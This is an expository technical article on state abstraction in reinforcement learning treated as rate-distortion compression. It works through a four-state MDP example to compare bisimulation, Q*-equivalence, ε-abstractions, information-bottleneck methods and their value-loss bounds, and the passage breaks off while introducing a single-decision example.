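# State abstraction in reinforcement learning as rate-distortion compression

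## States, abstractions and rate-distortion theory

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. The agent's surroundings can be in any of a number of states, and learning and planning get harder as that number grows. A state abstraction treats several states as one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of someone walking down an empty corridor toward the exit, who needs to know how far along they are but can ignore how close they are to the left-hand wall. Ignoring the distance to the wall reduces a grid of N by M positions to M without harming the walker's decisions.

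In most problems, merging states past a certain point reduces the agent's reward, so it matters how much reward is lost with each further degree of merging. Rate-distortion theory, part of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, addresses a similar question about how few bits are needed to reproduce a message within a given amount of error. Treating state abstraction as a case of that question requires some terms from both fields.

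### A decision problem with four states

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), rewards R(s, a) and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent sees the current state s, takes an action a, receives R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The discount factor multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now.

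A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. V^π(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on. Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes a first and follows π only afterwards:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V^π(s′)

V* and Q* stand for these quantities under an optimal policy, for which V*(s) is the largest of the Q*(s, a).

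A small MDP with actions a and b and γ = 0.9 will serve as the running example.

| State | Reward for a | Reward for b | Probability of moving to s1, s2, s3, s4 | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 14.5 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 14.5 |
| s3 | 3 | 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 16.5 |
| s4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 14.5 |

The transition probabilities don't depend on the action, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short. Each of their four columns adds up to 1 (for s1, 1/2 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/4), so a uniform distribution over the states stays uniform after a step. Since the agent can get from any state to any other, no other distribution stays the same, and in the long run the agent spends a quarter of its time in each state whatever actions it takes.

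The best action is a in s1, s2 and s3 and b in s4, with rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 1. These average 1.5 a step, which is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15 when discounted at 0.9. From s3 and s4 the next state is uniform, so V*(s3) = 3 + 0.9 × 15 = 16.5 and V*(s4) = 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. Suppose s1 and s2 are also worth 14.5. Both lead to s3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise to states worth 14.5, so the expected next value is 3/4 × 14.5 + 1/4 × 16.5 = 15. Their value is then 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, which matches the assumption. The equations have only one solution, so these values are correct. One wrong action, in any of the four states, lowers the expected return from that state by exactly 1.

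### Acting on merged states

A state abstraction φ maps the original states to abstract states, or labels. The map may be deterministic, in which case φ(s) is a single label, or random, in which case s receives label z with probability p(z|s), drawn again at each visit. At each step, the MDP produces a state s, the abstraction turns s into a label, and an abstract policy πφ chooses an action based only on that label. The original transition probabilities and rewards still apply. The abstraction and the abstract policy together define an ordinary policy for the original MDP, which takes action a in state s with probability Σ_z p(z|s) πφ(a|z).

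Because it is an ordinary policy, it has a value in the original problem, and the gap between that value and V* is the value loss. Abel measures this loss for the best policy that the labels allow, averaged over starting states. If all four states of the example share one label, the agent must behave the same way in all of them. Always taking a earns 1.25 a step on average and always taking b earns 0.75, so the agent does best by always taking a. This policy is worth 12.5 on average and the optimal policy is worth 15, so the value loss is 2.5.

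Labels can be sufficient for choosing optimal actions even if they do not form an MDP of their own. Suppose we merge only s1 and s2. The probability that s4 comes next is 0 from s1 and 1/2 from s2, so the label alone does not determine it. Bisimulation, an equivalence that requires both rewards and transitions to match, keeps the two states separate for this reason. But action a is optimal in both states, and their Q* values are the same, so an agent that cannot distinguish them can still act optimally.

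### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The number of labels is one measure of how much an abstraction keeps. Information theory offers finer ones. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log p(x),

with logarithms to base 2 here and below, so that the unit is the bit. Entropy measures uncertainty. The state in the example, uniform over four possibilities, has an entropy of 2 bits: two yes-or-no questions identify it. The optimal action, which is a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, has an entropy of only 0.811 bits.

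Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is symmetric in X and Y. Suppose there are four equally likely states and an abstraction merges only s1 and s2. Half the time the label identifies the state, and half the time it leaves one bit of uncertainty between s1 and s2, so the label carries 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits about the state. This equals the label's entropy, H(Sφ), and I(S; Sφ) = H(Sφ) holds for any deterministic abstraction. It can fail for a random one. If a fair coin toss decides the label regardless of the state, the label has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about the state.

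The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives low probability to outcomes that are common under p. If an expert takes action a nine times in ten and an imitator chooses between the same two actions by tossing a fair coin, the divergence of the expert's policy from the imitator's is 0.531 bits. Exchanging the roles gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the usual sense. If q rules out an outcome that p allows, the divergence is infinite.

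### The rate-distortion function

Rate-distortion theory starts from a source that emits s with probability p(s), the source distribution. For an MDP a natural choice is the share of time the agent spends in each state, which in the example is 1/4 each. An encoder p(z|s) assigns labels. A distortion function d(s, z), never negative, gives the penalty for letting z stand in for s. The rate is the mutual information I(S; Sφ), and the rate-distortion function is the smallest rate compatible with an average distortion of D or less:

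R(D) = min I(S; Sφ) over all encoders p(z|s) with E[d(s, z)] ≤ D.

By Shannon's theorem, if a source draws its symbols independently, a sender who encodes long runs of them together needs at least R(D) bits per symbol and can come close to that minimum.

Suppose the example has two labels, each recommending an action, and the distortion is 0 when the recommended action is optimal for the state and 1 otherwise. This distortion depends on the state only through its optimal action, so the source behaves like a coin with sides of probability 3/4 and 1/4. Its rate-distortion function is R(D) = h(1/4) − h(D), where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. Perfect recommendations need R(0) = 0.811 bits. Allowing one wrong recommendation in ten lowers the rate to 0.342 bits. The rate reaches zero at D = 1/4, because an agent that always takes a needs no information about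 the state and is wrong a quarter of the time.

To find points on the curve one usually trades the constraint for a price. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, write the combined objective as

F = I(S; Sφ) + β E[d(s, z)],

where the trade-off weight β sets how many bits a unit of distortion is worth. At β = 0 only compression counts and one label will do. As β grows the encoder spends more bits to avoid error. Each β picks out the point where the curve has slope −β.

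The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm minimises F by alternating two updates. Given the current overall frequency p(z) of each label, it recomputes the encoder, and given the encoder it recomputes the frequencies:

p(z|s) ← p(z) 2^(−β d(s, z)) / N(s)

p(z) ← Σ_s p(s) p(z|s)

Here N(s) is the number that makes the probabilities for s add up to 1. With natural logarithms, e replaces 2. A label is more likely to be assigned to a state if it distorts the state little and if it is already in wide use, since a common label takes fewer bits.

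With β = log 9, about 3.17, and both labels starting at probability 1/2, the first encoder gives every state its correct recommendation with probability 0.9. This raises the frequency of the label "a" to 0.7. The next round raises it to 0.767, and it eventually settles at 0.8125. The final encoder sends s1, s2 and s3 to "a" with probability 0.975, but sends s4 to "b" with probability only 0.675. The average error is 0.1 and the rate is 0.342 bits, matching the formula. Most of the error falls on s4, the only state that should be labelled "b". A deterministic abstraction cannot match this point because it labels each state either always correctly or always incorrectly, so its average error must be a multiple of 1/4.

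With d fixed, the algorithm reaches the global minimum, provided that every label starts with nonzero probability. Each update minimises the same function over one of the two distributions with the other held fixed, and because that function is jointly convex in both, the algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Tishby and colleagues caution that this guarantee covers assigning states to a given set of representatives, but not choosing the representatives as well. If what a label stands for changes as states move in and out of it, as happens when the agent re-optimises its action for each label, then d changes too, and the algorithm can settle in a local minimum.

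### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory does not specify how to choose the distortion function d. Tishby and colleagues regard this as its main weakness, since choosing d amounts to choosing which features of the signal matter. In their example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but nobody can write down the distortion function on sound waves under which the transcript is the right summary.

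They propose to name a second variable Y in place of a distortion, and to keep whatever helps to predict it. For speech, Y might be the words. For an agent learning from an expert, it is the expert's action. The information bottleneck minimises

I(S; Sφ) − β I(Sφ; Y),

where the label may depend on Y only by way of the state. A distortion function then emerges from the mathematics. Up to a constant, the objective equals I(S; Sφ) + β E[KL(p(y|s)‖p(y|z))], so the penalty for giving s the label z is the divergence between what s implies about Y and what z implies about Y. The algorithm is Blahut-Arimoto with this divergence in the place of d, plus a third update that recomputes what each label implies:

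p(y|z) ← Σ_s p(y|s) p(s|z).

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, remarks that the use of mutual information in this objective seems to have rested at first on intuition rather than on the solution of a well-posed coding problem. Researchers later linked the objective to such a problem, compression under a logarithmic penalty for bad forecasts.

With the third update, the method is also no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. The distortion now depends on p(y|z), which depends on the encoder, which depends on the distortion. Tishby and colleagues show that the three updates still decrease a single function, which is convex in each distribution separately. It is not convex in all of them together, so the iteration can stop at a point that can be improved only by changing several distributions at once.

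The four-state example has such a point. Let Y be the optimal action, let s1, s2 and s3 share a label, let s4 have its own, and set β = 0.5. The labels use 0.811 bits and predict the action perfectly. Merging all four states would use no bits and lose 0.811 bits of prediction. Weighted by β, that loss is only 0.406, so merging gives a better value of the objective. The algorithm never merges them because the shared label currently implies action a with certainty, which makes the divergence of s4 from it infinite. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, warn that these infinite divergences make the updates vacuous. They know of no efficient method for finding the global optimum, and they cite a proof by Mumey and Gedeon that a closely related problem is NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely.

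Another difficulty arises when the state determines Y, as it does for any expert with a deterministic policy. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2018) proves that varying β then fails to trace out the trade-off curve. In the example, a label can carry at most as many bits about the action as it carries about the state, so each bit of rate adds at most one bit of prediction, and the curve is a straight line up to 0.811 bits. When β is below 1, the best encoder uses a single label, and when β is above 1, it keeps all 0.811 bits. No value of β singles out a compromise between them. The right-or-wrong distortion used earlier has a curved R(D) on the same states, so the problem comes from the divergence rather than the example. Kolchinsky and Tracey also show that the problem persists approximately when Y is nearly a function of the source,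 so a little randomness in the expert's behaviour lessens it without removing it.

### The deterministic bottleneck

The encoders so far have been random, whereas most state abstractions in reinforcement learning are plain groupings. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, arrive at groupings by changing the measure of compression. They replace the mutual information with the entropy of the label and minimise

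H(Sφ) − β I(Sφ; Y).

The two objectives differ by H(Sφ|S), the randomness in the assignment of labels. The original bottleneck in effect pays the encoder for being random, and the new one does not. To solve it, Strouse and Schwab put that randomness back with a weight α, derive the updates, and let α go to zero. The probabilities then collapse onto a single label for each state:

φ(s) = the label z with the largest value of log p(z) − β KL(p(y|s)‖p(y|z)).

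The term log p(z) favours labels that already cover many states, which keeps the number of labels down. Once no state uses a label, it never comes back, so the authors begin with as many labels as states. The rule amounts to running the ordinary bottleneck and rounding every state to its most probable label at each step. Rounding only once, at the end, would usually give a worse grouping. The authors concede a gap in the derivation, since the limit of the solutions is not guaranteed to solve the limiting problem, though they would be surprised if it did not.

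Whether compression should minimise entropy depends on its purpose. Tishby and colleagues state that the entropy of the codebook is normally not the quantity one wants to minimise. Strouse and Schwab argue that mutual information is the right measure for communicating the labels, but entropy is the right one for storing or representing them. They compared the original bottleneck with a deterministic version on random synthetic distributions with 256 source values and 32 values of Y. The two methods did about equally well on the original bottleneck's objective. On the entropy objective, the original did badly when β was small, and its labels sometimes had more entropy than the source data, because it reduced mutual information by scattering each source value across many labels. The deterministic version also ran two to five times faster. Scattering is clearly the wrong kind of compression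 for an agent that must learn something about each label separately, so Strouse and Schwab's argument is stronger in that case.

*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that capping the number of labels is one way to guarantee a cap on entropy. However, a map with low entropy can still have many labels if most of them are rare.

Abel and colleagues ask how few abstract states an agent can use and still act nearly as well as an expert. They study apprenticeship learning, in which the agent can observe the expert's policy. The source is the stream of states the expert visits, the encoder is the state abstraction, and the variable to predict is the expert's action.

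## Which states can be merged, and what merging costs

Researchers asked which states an agent can merge long before anyone described merging as compression. Some of the conditions they found are exact, and merging under them loses nothing. Others allow small differences between merged states and bound the reward the agent can lose as a result. The bits that remain under each condition are easy to count.

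### Exact equivalences

Bisimulation is the strictest condition in common use. It comes from concurrency theory, the study of processes that run at the same time. Givan, Dean and Greig set out a version for MDPs in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they yield the same reward and lead to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability.

The definition is circular because checking the transitions requires knowing the classes. The usual solution is to start with classes that are too large and split them until no more splits are needed. In the four-state example, splitting by reward alone puts s3 and s4 in classes of their own and leaves s1 and s2 together. But s1 and s2 have different probabilities of leading to s4, so they must be split too. Each state then has its own class, so bisimulation keeps all 2 bits.

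In problems with bisimilar states, the labels form a smaller MDP, because the reward and the probability of each next label depend only on the current label and the action. An agent can use this smaller model to compute the value of any policy defined on the labels, including bad ones.

An agent can act well without all of that information. Q*-equivalence merges two states if Q* is the same in both for every action. In s1 and s2, action a has value 14.5 and action b has value 13.5. These values are 16.5 and 15.5 in s3, and 13.5 and 14.5 in s4. So s1 and s2 merge, the others stay separate, and the label carries 1.5 bits. The label still determines the value of every action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

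Best-action equivalence merges states that share an optimal action, even if the action's value differs between them. It puts s1, s2 and s3 in one class and s4 in another. This takes 0.811 bits, the minimum needed to act optimally in every state.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders these conditions and two others from finest to coarsest. Any abstraction that meets one condition also meets all the coarser ones.

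| Condition | What merged states have in common | Classes in the example | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Rewards, and transition probabilities into every class | Four single states | 2 |
| Q^π-equivalence | Q^π for every action and every policy π | Four single states | 2 |
| Q*-equivalence | Q* for every action | s1 and s2; s3; s4 | 1.5 |
| a*-irrelevance | An optimal action, and V* | s1 and s2; s3; s4 | 1.5 |
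| Best-action equivalence | An optimal action | s1, s2 and s3; s4 | 0.811 |

Q^π-equivalence separates s1 from s2 because some policies do better from one than from the other. For example, always taking action a gives an expected return of 12.54 from s1 and 11.96 from s2.

All five conditions allow optimal behaviour. Abel lists the value loss of best-action equivalence as zero, but also cites a theorem by Li and colleagues that this equivalence does not always preserve the optimal policy. Both are right, because the zero loss refers to the policies that the labels allow, while the theorem refers to the policy that an agent finds by planning with the labels.

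To see the difference, suppose the example has a fifth state that no other state leads to. There, action a leads to s3 with no reward, and action b leads to s1 with a reward of 0.1. Action a is better, since its value is 0.9 × 16.5 = 14.85 and b's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 14.5 = 13.15. Now suppose s1, s2 and s3 share a label and the fifth state has its own. The abstraction meets the condition, because only states with the same optimal action share a label. But an agent that plans with the labels treats s1 and s3 as the same state, so it chooses b for the extra 0.1 and loses 1.7 in value. The optimal policy can still be expressed with these labels, but the agent doesn't find it because merging s1 and s3 hides the difference in their values. Planning with the labels is safe under a*-irrelevance, which doesn't allow states with different values to merge. Merging such states can also mislead an agent that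 has to learn by trial and error.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

How much an agent gains from exact merging depends on how regular its environment is. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) describe Upworld, a grid with ten rows and four columns where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the top. All states in a row have the same Q*, so the forty states reduce to ten, and wider rows would give a larger saving. But in a randomly generated MDP with a hundred states, they found no two states with the same Q*, so none could be merged exactly.

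For the second kind of problem they replace equality with a tolerance ε. An ε-abstraction on Q* merges s and t only if

|Q*(s, a) − Q*(t, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

The agent then plans in an abstract MDP, where each abstract state's reward and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the states it contains. The weights can be any that add up to 1. If the agent follows this model's optimal policy in the original MDP, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value from any starting state.

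The proof has three steps. Write Qφ for the optimal action values in the averaged model, and δ for the largest gap between Q*(s, a) and Qφ(φ(s), a) over all states and actions. By definition, Qφ(z, a) is a weighted average, over the states g with label z, of

R(g, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|g, a) max_a′ Qφ(φ(s′), a′).

Replacing Qφ with Q* turns this expression into Q*(g, a) and changes its value by at most γδ. Since g and s share a label, Q*(g, a) is within ε of Q*(s, a). So δ ≤ ε + γδ, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

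Next, consider a single decision in state s. The agent takes the action a′ with the highest Qφ, although a* may be the action that is really best. Then

Q*(s, a′) ≥ Qφ(φ(s), a′) − δ ≥ Qφ(φ(s), a*) − δ ≥ V*(s) − 2δ.

One decision made with the averaged model, with optimal behaviour afterwards, therefore costs at most 2δ, or 2ε/(1 − γ).

Finally, the agent makes such a decision at every step, and a loss t steps away is weighted by γᵗ. The total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ)².

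Abel and colleagues prove the first step with a longer argument, an induction over hybrid processes that follow the abstract model for a number of steps and then the original one. They note that Marcus Hutter had obtained the same bound with a different proof, in a study of problems that need not be MDPs.

In his thesis, Abel writes the bound as 2ε·RMax/(1 − γ)², where RMax is the largest reward. The extra factor of RMax would make no difference in the 2017 paper, which scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. With other reward scales it changes the bound, and nothing in the proof justifies it. ε is a difference between two values of Q*, so it is already in units of reward. If every reward grows tenfold, ε and the true loss also grow tenfold, but ε·RMax grows a hundredfold. The factor is correct only if ε is defined as a fraction of the largest reward.

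One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) is the price of planning with averages. Suppose that the agent instead picks one state t from each class and takes the action a that is optimal in t throughout the class. For any other state s in the class,

Q*(s, a) ≥ V*(t) − ε ≥ V*(s) − 2ε,

so each decision costs at most 2ε and the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The best policy that the labels allow must do at least as well. With γ = 0.9 this limit is ten times lower than the other, although the agent needs to know an optimal action for one state in each class to be sure of meeting it.

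The bound for planning with averages is useful only for small ε. If rewards lie between 0 and RMax, no policy can lose more than RMax/(1 − γ), so the bound is trivial once ε reaches RMax(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.95 and rewards up to 1, that happens at ε = 0.025, even though optimal values can be as high as 20.

### Comparing models instead of values

Merging states is meant to make a problem easier to solve, but an agent must have more or less solved it already to check whether two states have similar Q*. Model similarity avoids this by comparing rewards and transitions instead. It lets states share a label if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε_R and their probabilities of moving into each class differ by at most ε_T. When both tolerances are zero, this is bisimulation. Dean, Givan and Leach had used a similar condition in 1997, but for each class they kept a range of possible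 rewards and transition probabilities instead of an average.

With both tolerances equal to ε, Abel and colleagues gave the bound

[2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1)]/(1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. Their proof first limits how far apart Q* can be within a class, and then applies the result for ε-abstractions on Q*. One step of it doesn't hold. The proof treats all states in a class as if they had the same value, so that only the total probability of entering the class matters. But two states can be equally likely to lead into a class and still lead to different members of it.

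Abel credits Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, with catching a mistake in the proof and with a bound that has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. In the thesis it reads

RMax[2ε_R + 2γε_T(|Sφ| − 1)]/(1 − γ)²,

where |Sφ| is the number of abstract states. A factor of 1/(1 − γ) can go because model similarity controls more than the optimal values. If the averaged model is nearly right about rewards and transitions between classes, then it is nearly right about the value of every policy defined on the labels, to within some δ, and about the optimal values as well. Hence the policy that looks best in the model is worth at least its value in the model minus δ, and that is at least V* − 2δ. The agent pays 2δ once for the whole future instead of paying it again at each decision.

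Ali Taïga and colleagues prove that for every tolerance between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which planning with the averaged model still produces a suboptimal policy.

The bound can also be very loose. Merging s1 and s2 in the example loses no value. Their rewards are identical, but their probabilities of moving to s4 differ by 1/2. With ε_R = 0, ε_T = 1/2, three abstract states and RMax = 3, the improved bound is 540, although no policy in the example can have a value above 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

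### A distance that measures how far states are from bisimilar

Model similarity depends on the chosen classes because it compares the probabilities of transitions into those classes. Exact bisimulation doesn't have this problem, but changing one reward by a thousandth is enough to split a class. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) avoids both problems by defining a distance between every pair of states. Bisimilar states remain close if the rewards or probabilities change slightly.

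The distance d satisfies

d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(T(·|s, a), T(·|t, a)) ].

W_d is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance. It is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, where each unit moved from u to v adds d(u, v) to the total. Two states are therefore close if their rewards are close and they lead to states that are close.

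Since d appears on both sides, it is a fixed point of the equation. To find it, one sets all distances to zero, computes the right-hand side, puts the result back in and repeats. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, which is less than 1, so the distances converge to a unique solution. In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup extend the definition to problems with infinitely many states. Their earlier methods could compute the distances in finite MDPs to any accuracy, and they used these distances to merge states. The convergence argument does not cover problems without discounting, where γ equals 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) addresses these problems with other tools.

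In the example, the distance between s1 and s4 comes first. Their rewards differ by 1 for either action. To turn the transition probabilities of s1, which are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), into the uniform ones of s4, one shifts 1/4 from s1 to s4. So

d(s1, s4) = 1 + 0.9 × 1/4 × d(s1, s4),

which gives 1/0.775, or about 1.29. The rewards of s1 and s2 are the same, but turning the transition probabilities of one into those of the other takes a shift of 1/2 between s1 and s4. This puts s1 and s2 at a distance of 0.9 × 1/2 × 1.29, or about 0.58.

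The distance is never smaller than the difference in optimal value. To prove this, compute V* by value iteration, which starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly replaces the value of each state by

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V_n(s′) ].

Suppose that |V_n(u) − V_n(v)| ≤ d(u, v) for all pairs of states, which holds at the start because all values are zero. Then shifting a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected value of V_n by at most d(u, v), so the expected next values from s and t differ by at most W_d. After the difference in rewards is added, each action's value differs between s and t by at most d(s, t), and so does the maximum over actions. The inequality therefore holds for V_{n+1} and, in the limit, for V*. The same argument for each action separately shows that |Q*(s, a) − Q*(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t).

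Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, calls a distance Bellman-compatible if it is at least as large as the difference one Bellman update can produce, for all the value functions considered. He notes that grouping states at distance zero from each other gives the coarsest bisimulation. He works with a wider class of abstractions, MDP homomorphisms, which can also match an action in one state to a different action in another.

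The states s1 and s2 have identical Q*, but their distance is 0.58 because it reflects mistakes that an optimal agent would never make. The distance is the difference between their values for an agent that always takes a, which are 12.54 for s1 and 11.96 for s2. This agent takes the wrong action whenever it reaches s4, and s2 leads there more often.

### Similar values, different actions

For each pair of states in the example, the table below compares the two similarity measures with the value loss from merging the pair.

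| Merged pair | Largest difference in Q* | Bisimulation metric | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| s1 (or s2) and s3 | 2 | 2.29 | 0 |
| s1 (or s2) and s4 | 1 | 1.29 | 2.5 |
| s3 and s4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

State s3 can be merged with s1 and s2 without losing reward, because a is the best action in all three. An ε-abstraction can merge all three only if ε is at least 2, which makes the bound on the loss from planning with averages 2 × 2/0.01 = 400. Abel's extra factor would raise it to 1,200. The tighter bound for the best policy on the labels is 40. All three bounds exceed 30, the most any policy could earn, and an agent that took the wrong action at every step would lose only 10.

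Loose bounds are common in this field, but here the measure also ranks the merges incorrectly, which is a more serious problem. Both Q* and the metric place s1 closer to s4, which has a different optimal action, than to s3, which has the same one. The stricter tolerance, ε = 1, lets an agent merge s1, s2 and s4 and keep s3 apart, but forbids merging s1, s2 and s3 and keeping s4 apart. Both groupings take 0.811 bits, but the forbidden one loses less. The permitted one loses 2.5, as much as a single label for all four states, which takes no bits.

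The trouble is that s3 gives 2 more reward than s1 whatever the agent does. The extra reward raises Q* equally for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. In their 2017 paper, Abel and colleagues also consider a condition that is less sensitive to this. It compares the Boltzmann distributions of two states, in which an action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power Q*(s, a). Adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the distribution unchanged. Action a has probability 0.731 and action b has 0.269 in s1, s2 and s3, and these are reversed in s4. Under this condition, merging s1, s2 and s3, which loses no value, needs no tolerance.

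The condition groups the states in the example correctly, but its theorem does not give a sound bound for this case. The theorem assumes that the sums of the exponentials for merged states differ by at most a constant times ε. With ε = 0 the sums would have to be equal, but the sum for s3 is e², or about 7.4, times the sum for s1. The proof also replaces e^x with 1 + x and drops the error. That error is small only when x is close to zero, but the optimal values in the example are around 15.

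Another limitation is that neither ε nor the metric accounts for how often the agent visits a state. If it reached s4 once in a million steps, merging s4 with s1 would do almost no harm on average, yet the two states could be as far apart as before. An average distortion, as used in rate-distortion theory, would reflect how often the agent visits each state.

### Experiments with ε-abstractions

In practice, merging states can lose much less value than the bounds allow. Abel reports tests on three problems with γ = 0.95, as in the 2017 paper. In Taxi, a standard test problem, the agent drives around a grid, picking up passengers and taking them to their destinations. Minefield is a ten-by-four grid with five randomly placed mines. Stepping on a mine earns nothing; otherwise, moving up from the top row earns 1 and any other move earns 0.2. The third problem is the random MDP with a hundred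 states and three actions. Each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states with equal probability.

For each problem, Abel computed Q*, went through the states in random order, and added each one to a class if the tolerance ε allowed it. He weighted all states in a class equally. For each ε, he recorded the number of abstract states and how much reward the resulting policy obtained from the initial state, averaged over 200 runs for Taxi and the random MDP and 20 for Minefield.

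In Minefield, the number of abstract states fell as ε grew, and the policy stayed very nearly optimal. In Taxi, little changed up to ε = 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025 the number of states dropped without any loss of value, and beyond 0.025 the value dropped as well. Abel attributes the sharp fall in value to Taxi's goal, because the agent can't earn any reward once the labels omit information it needs to deliver the passengers. In the random MDP, the number of states and the value both declined smoothly, because many policies are nearly optimal there and an agent that loses one can use another.

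With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20, and the general bound reaches that value at ε = 0.025, so it is uninformative from there on. In Taxi, the losses happen to begin at about this tolerance. In the 2017 paper, Abel and colleagues also draw Minefield and the random MDP after merging with ε = 0.5, where the bound is 400. Most of the good results in these two problems may therefore be due more to the problems themselves than to the theorem, which covers the worst case over all MDPs.

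The experiments show how many states an agent could merge, but they don't show how much work merging would save, because Abel had to solve each problem to obtain Q* before building the abstraction. Abel also measured compression by counting abstract states, so a class the agent rarely enters counts as much as one it enters often.

### Finding a small abstraction

Going through the states in random order does not generally produce the fewest classes. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved that finding the smallest ε-abstraction is NP-hard. The difficulty arises because two states that are both similar to a third may not be similar to each other. In the example with ε = 2, s1 is similar enough to both s3 and s4, but s3 and s4 differ by 3, so s1 can join either of them but not both. In a large problem, each such choice limits the later ones.

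Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with a condition that does carry over. They divide the range of possible values into buckets of width d and merge two states if, for every action, their values of Q* fall into the same bucket:

⌈Q*(s, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q*(t, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. If s shares its buckets with t, and t with u, then s shares them with u. The classes follow directly from the condition, and nobody has to choose between groupings. Abel's algorithm compares every pair of states once, so its running time grows with the square of the number of states. In fact one pass is enough, since each state's buckets depend only on that state. Values in the same bucket differ by at most d, so the bounds for ε-abstractions apply with d in the place of ε.

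The bucketed abstraction can have more classes than the smallest ε-abstraction. Set the bucket width d to ε and take any class of the smallest ε-abstraction. For a given action, the values of Q* in the class span at most ε, so they fall into at most two neighbouring buckets. Each action therefore splits the class into at most two pieces, and all |A| actions together split it into at most 2^|A|. The bucketed abstraction thus has at most 2^|A| times as many classes as the smallest one. For two actions the factor is 4, which may be acceptable. For the six actions of Taxi it is 64, which is too weak a bound to rule out an abstraction with as many states as the original problem.

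Assigning states to buckets still requires knowing Q*. The 2018 paper deals with agents that face many related tasks. Such an agent can estimate Q* on tasks it has already solved and merge states only if they fall in the same bucket in nearly all of those tasks. Abel warns that the worst-case loss can be high, because the merged states may not be similar in a new task.

Buckets don't solve the problem with s4 either. With d = 2, the values for a and b fall into buckets 8 and 7 in s1 and s2, 9 and 8 in s3, and 7 and 8 in s4. This gives three classes and no loss, whereas an ε-abstraction with ε = 2 could reduce the states to two classes. With d = 3, the values in s1, s2 and s4 all fall into bucket 5 and those in s3 into bucket 6. The agent then has to treat s4 like s1 and s2, and it loses 2.5.

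## Value loss as the measure of distortion

The similarity measures of the last section can forbid a merge that loses no value and allow one that loses a sixth of the agent's value. Using the value loss itself as the distortion would avoid this, but rate-distortion theory restricts what can serve as a distortion. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Ho, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) gives the theory's inputs as a fixed information source and a distortion function. For state abstraction, this means that the penalty for giving a state a certain label can't depend on how the other states are labelled, and the probabilities used to average the penalties can't depend on the labels either.

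### A single decision

Both conditions can hold when the agent decides only once. In *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, Walsh (2026) considers a system that must act on its evidence, verify it or abstain. Its confidence is 90% in each of two states, but the evidence has a clean origin in one and a doubtful origin in the other. Acting is worth 0.5 in the clean state and −0.1 in the doubtful state. Verifying is worth 0.35 in both, and abstaining is worth 0. An option's regret is how much less it is worth than the best option in the same state, so verifying has a regret of 0.15 in the clean state and acting has a regret of 0.45 in the doubtful one.

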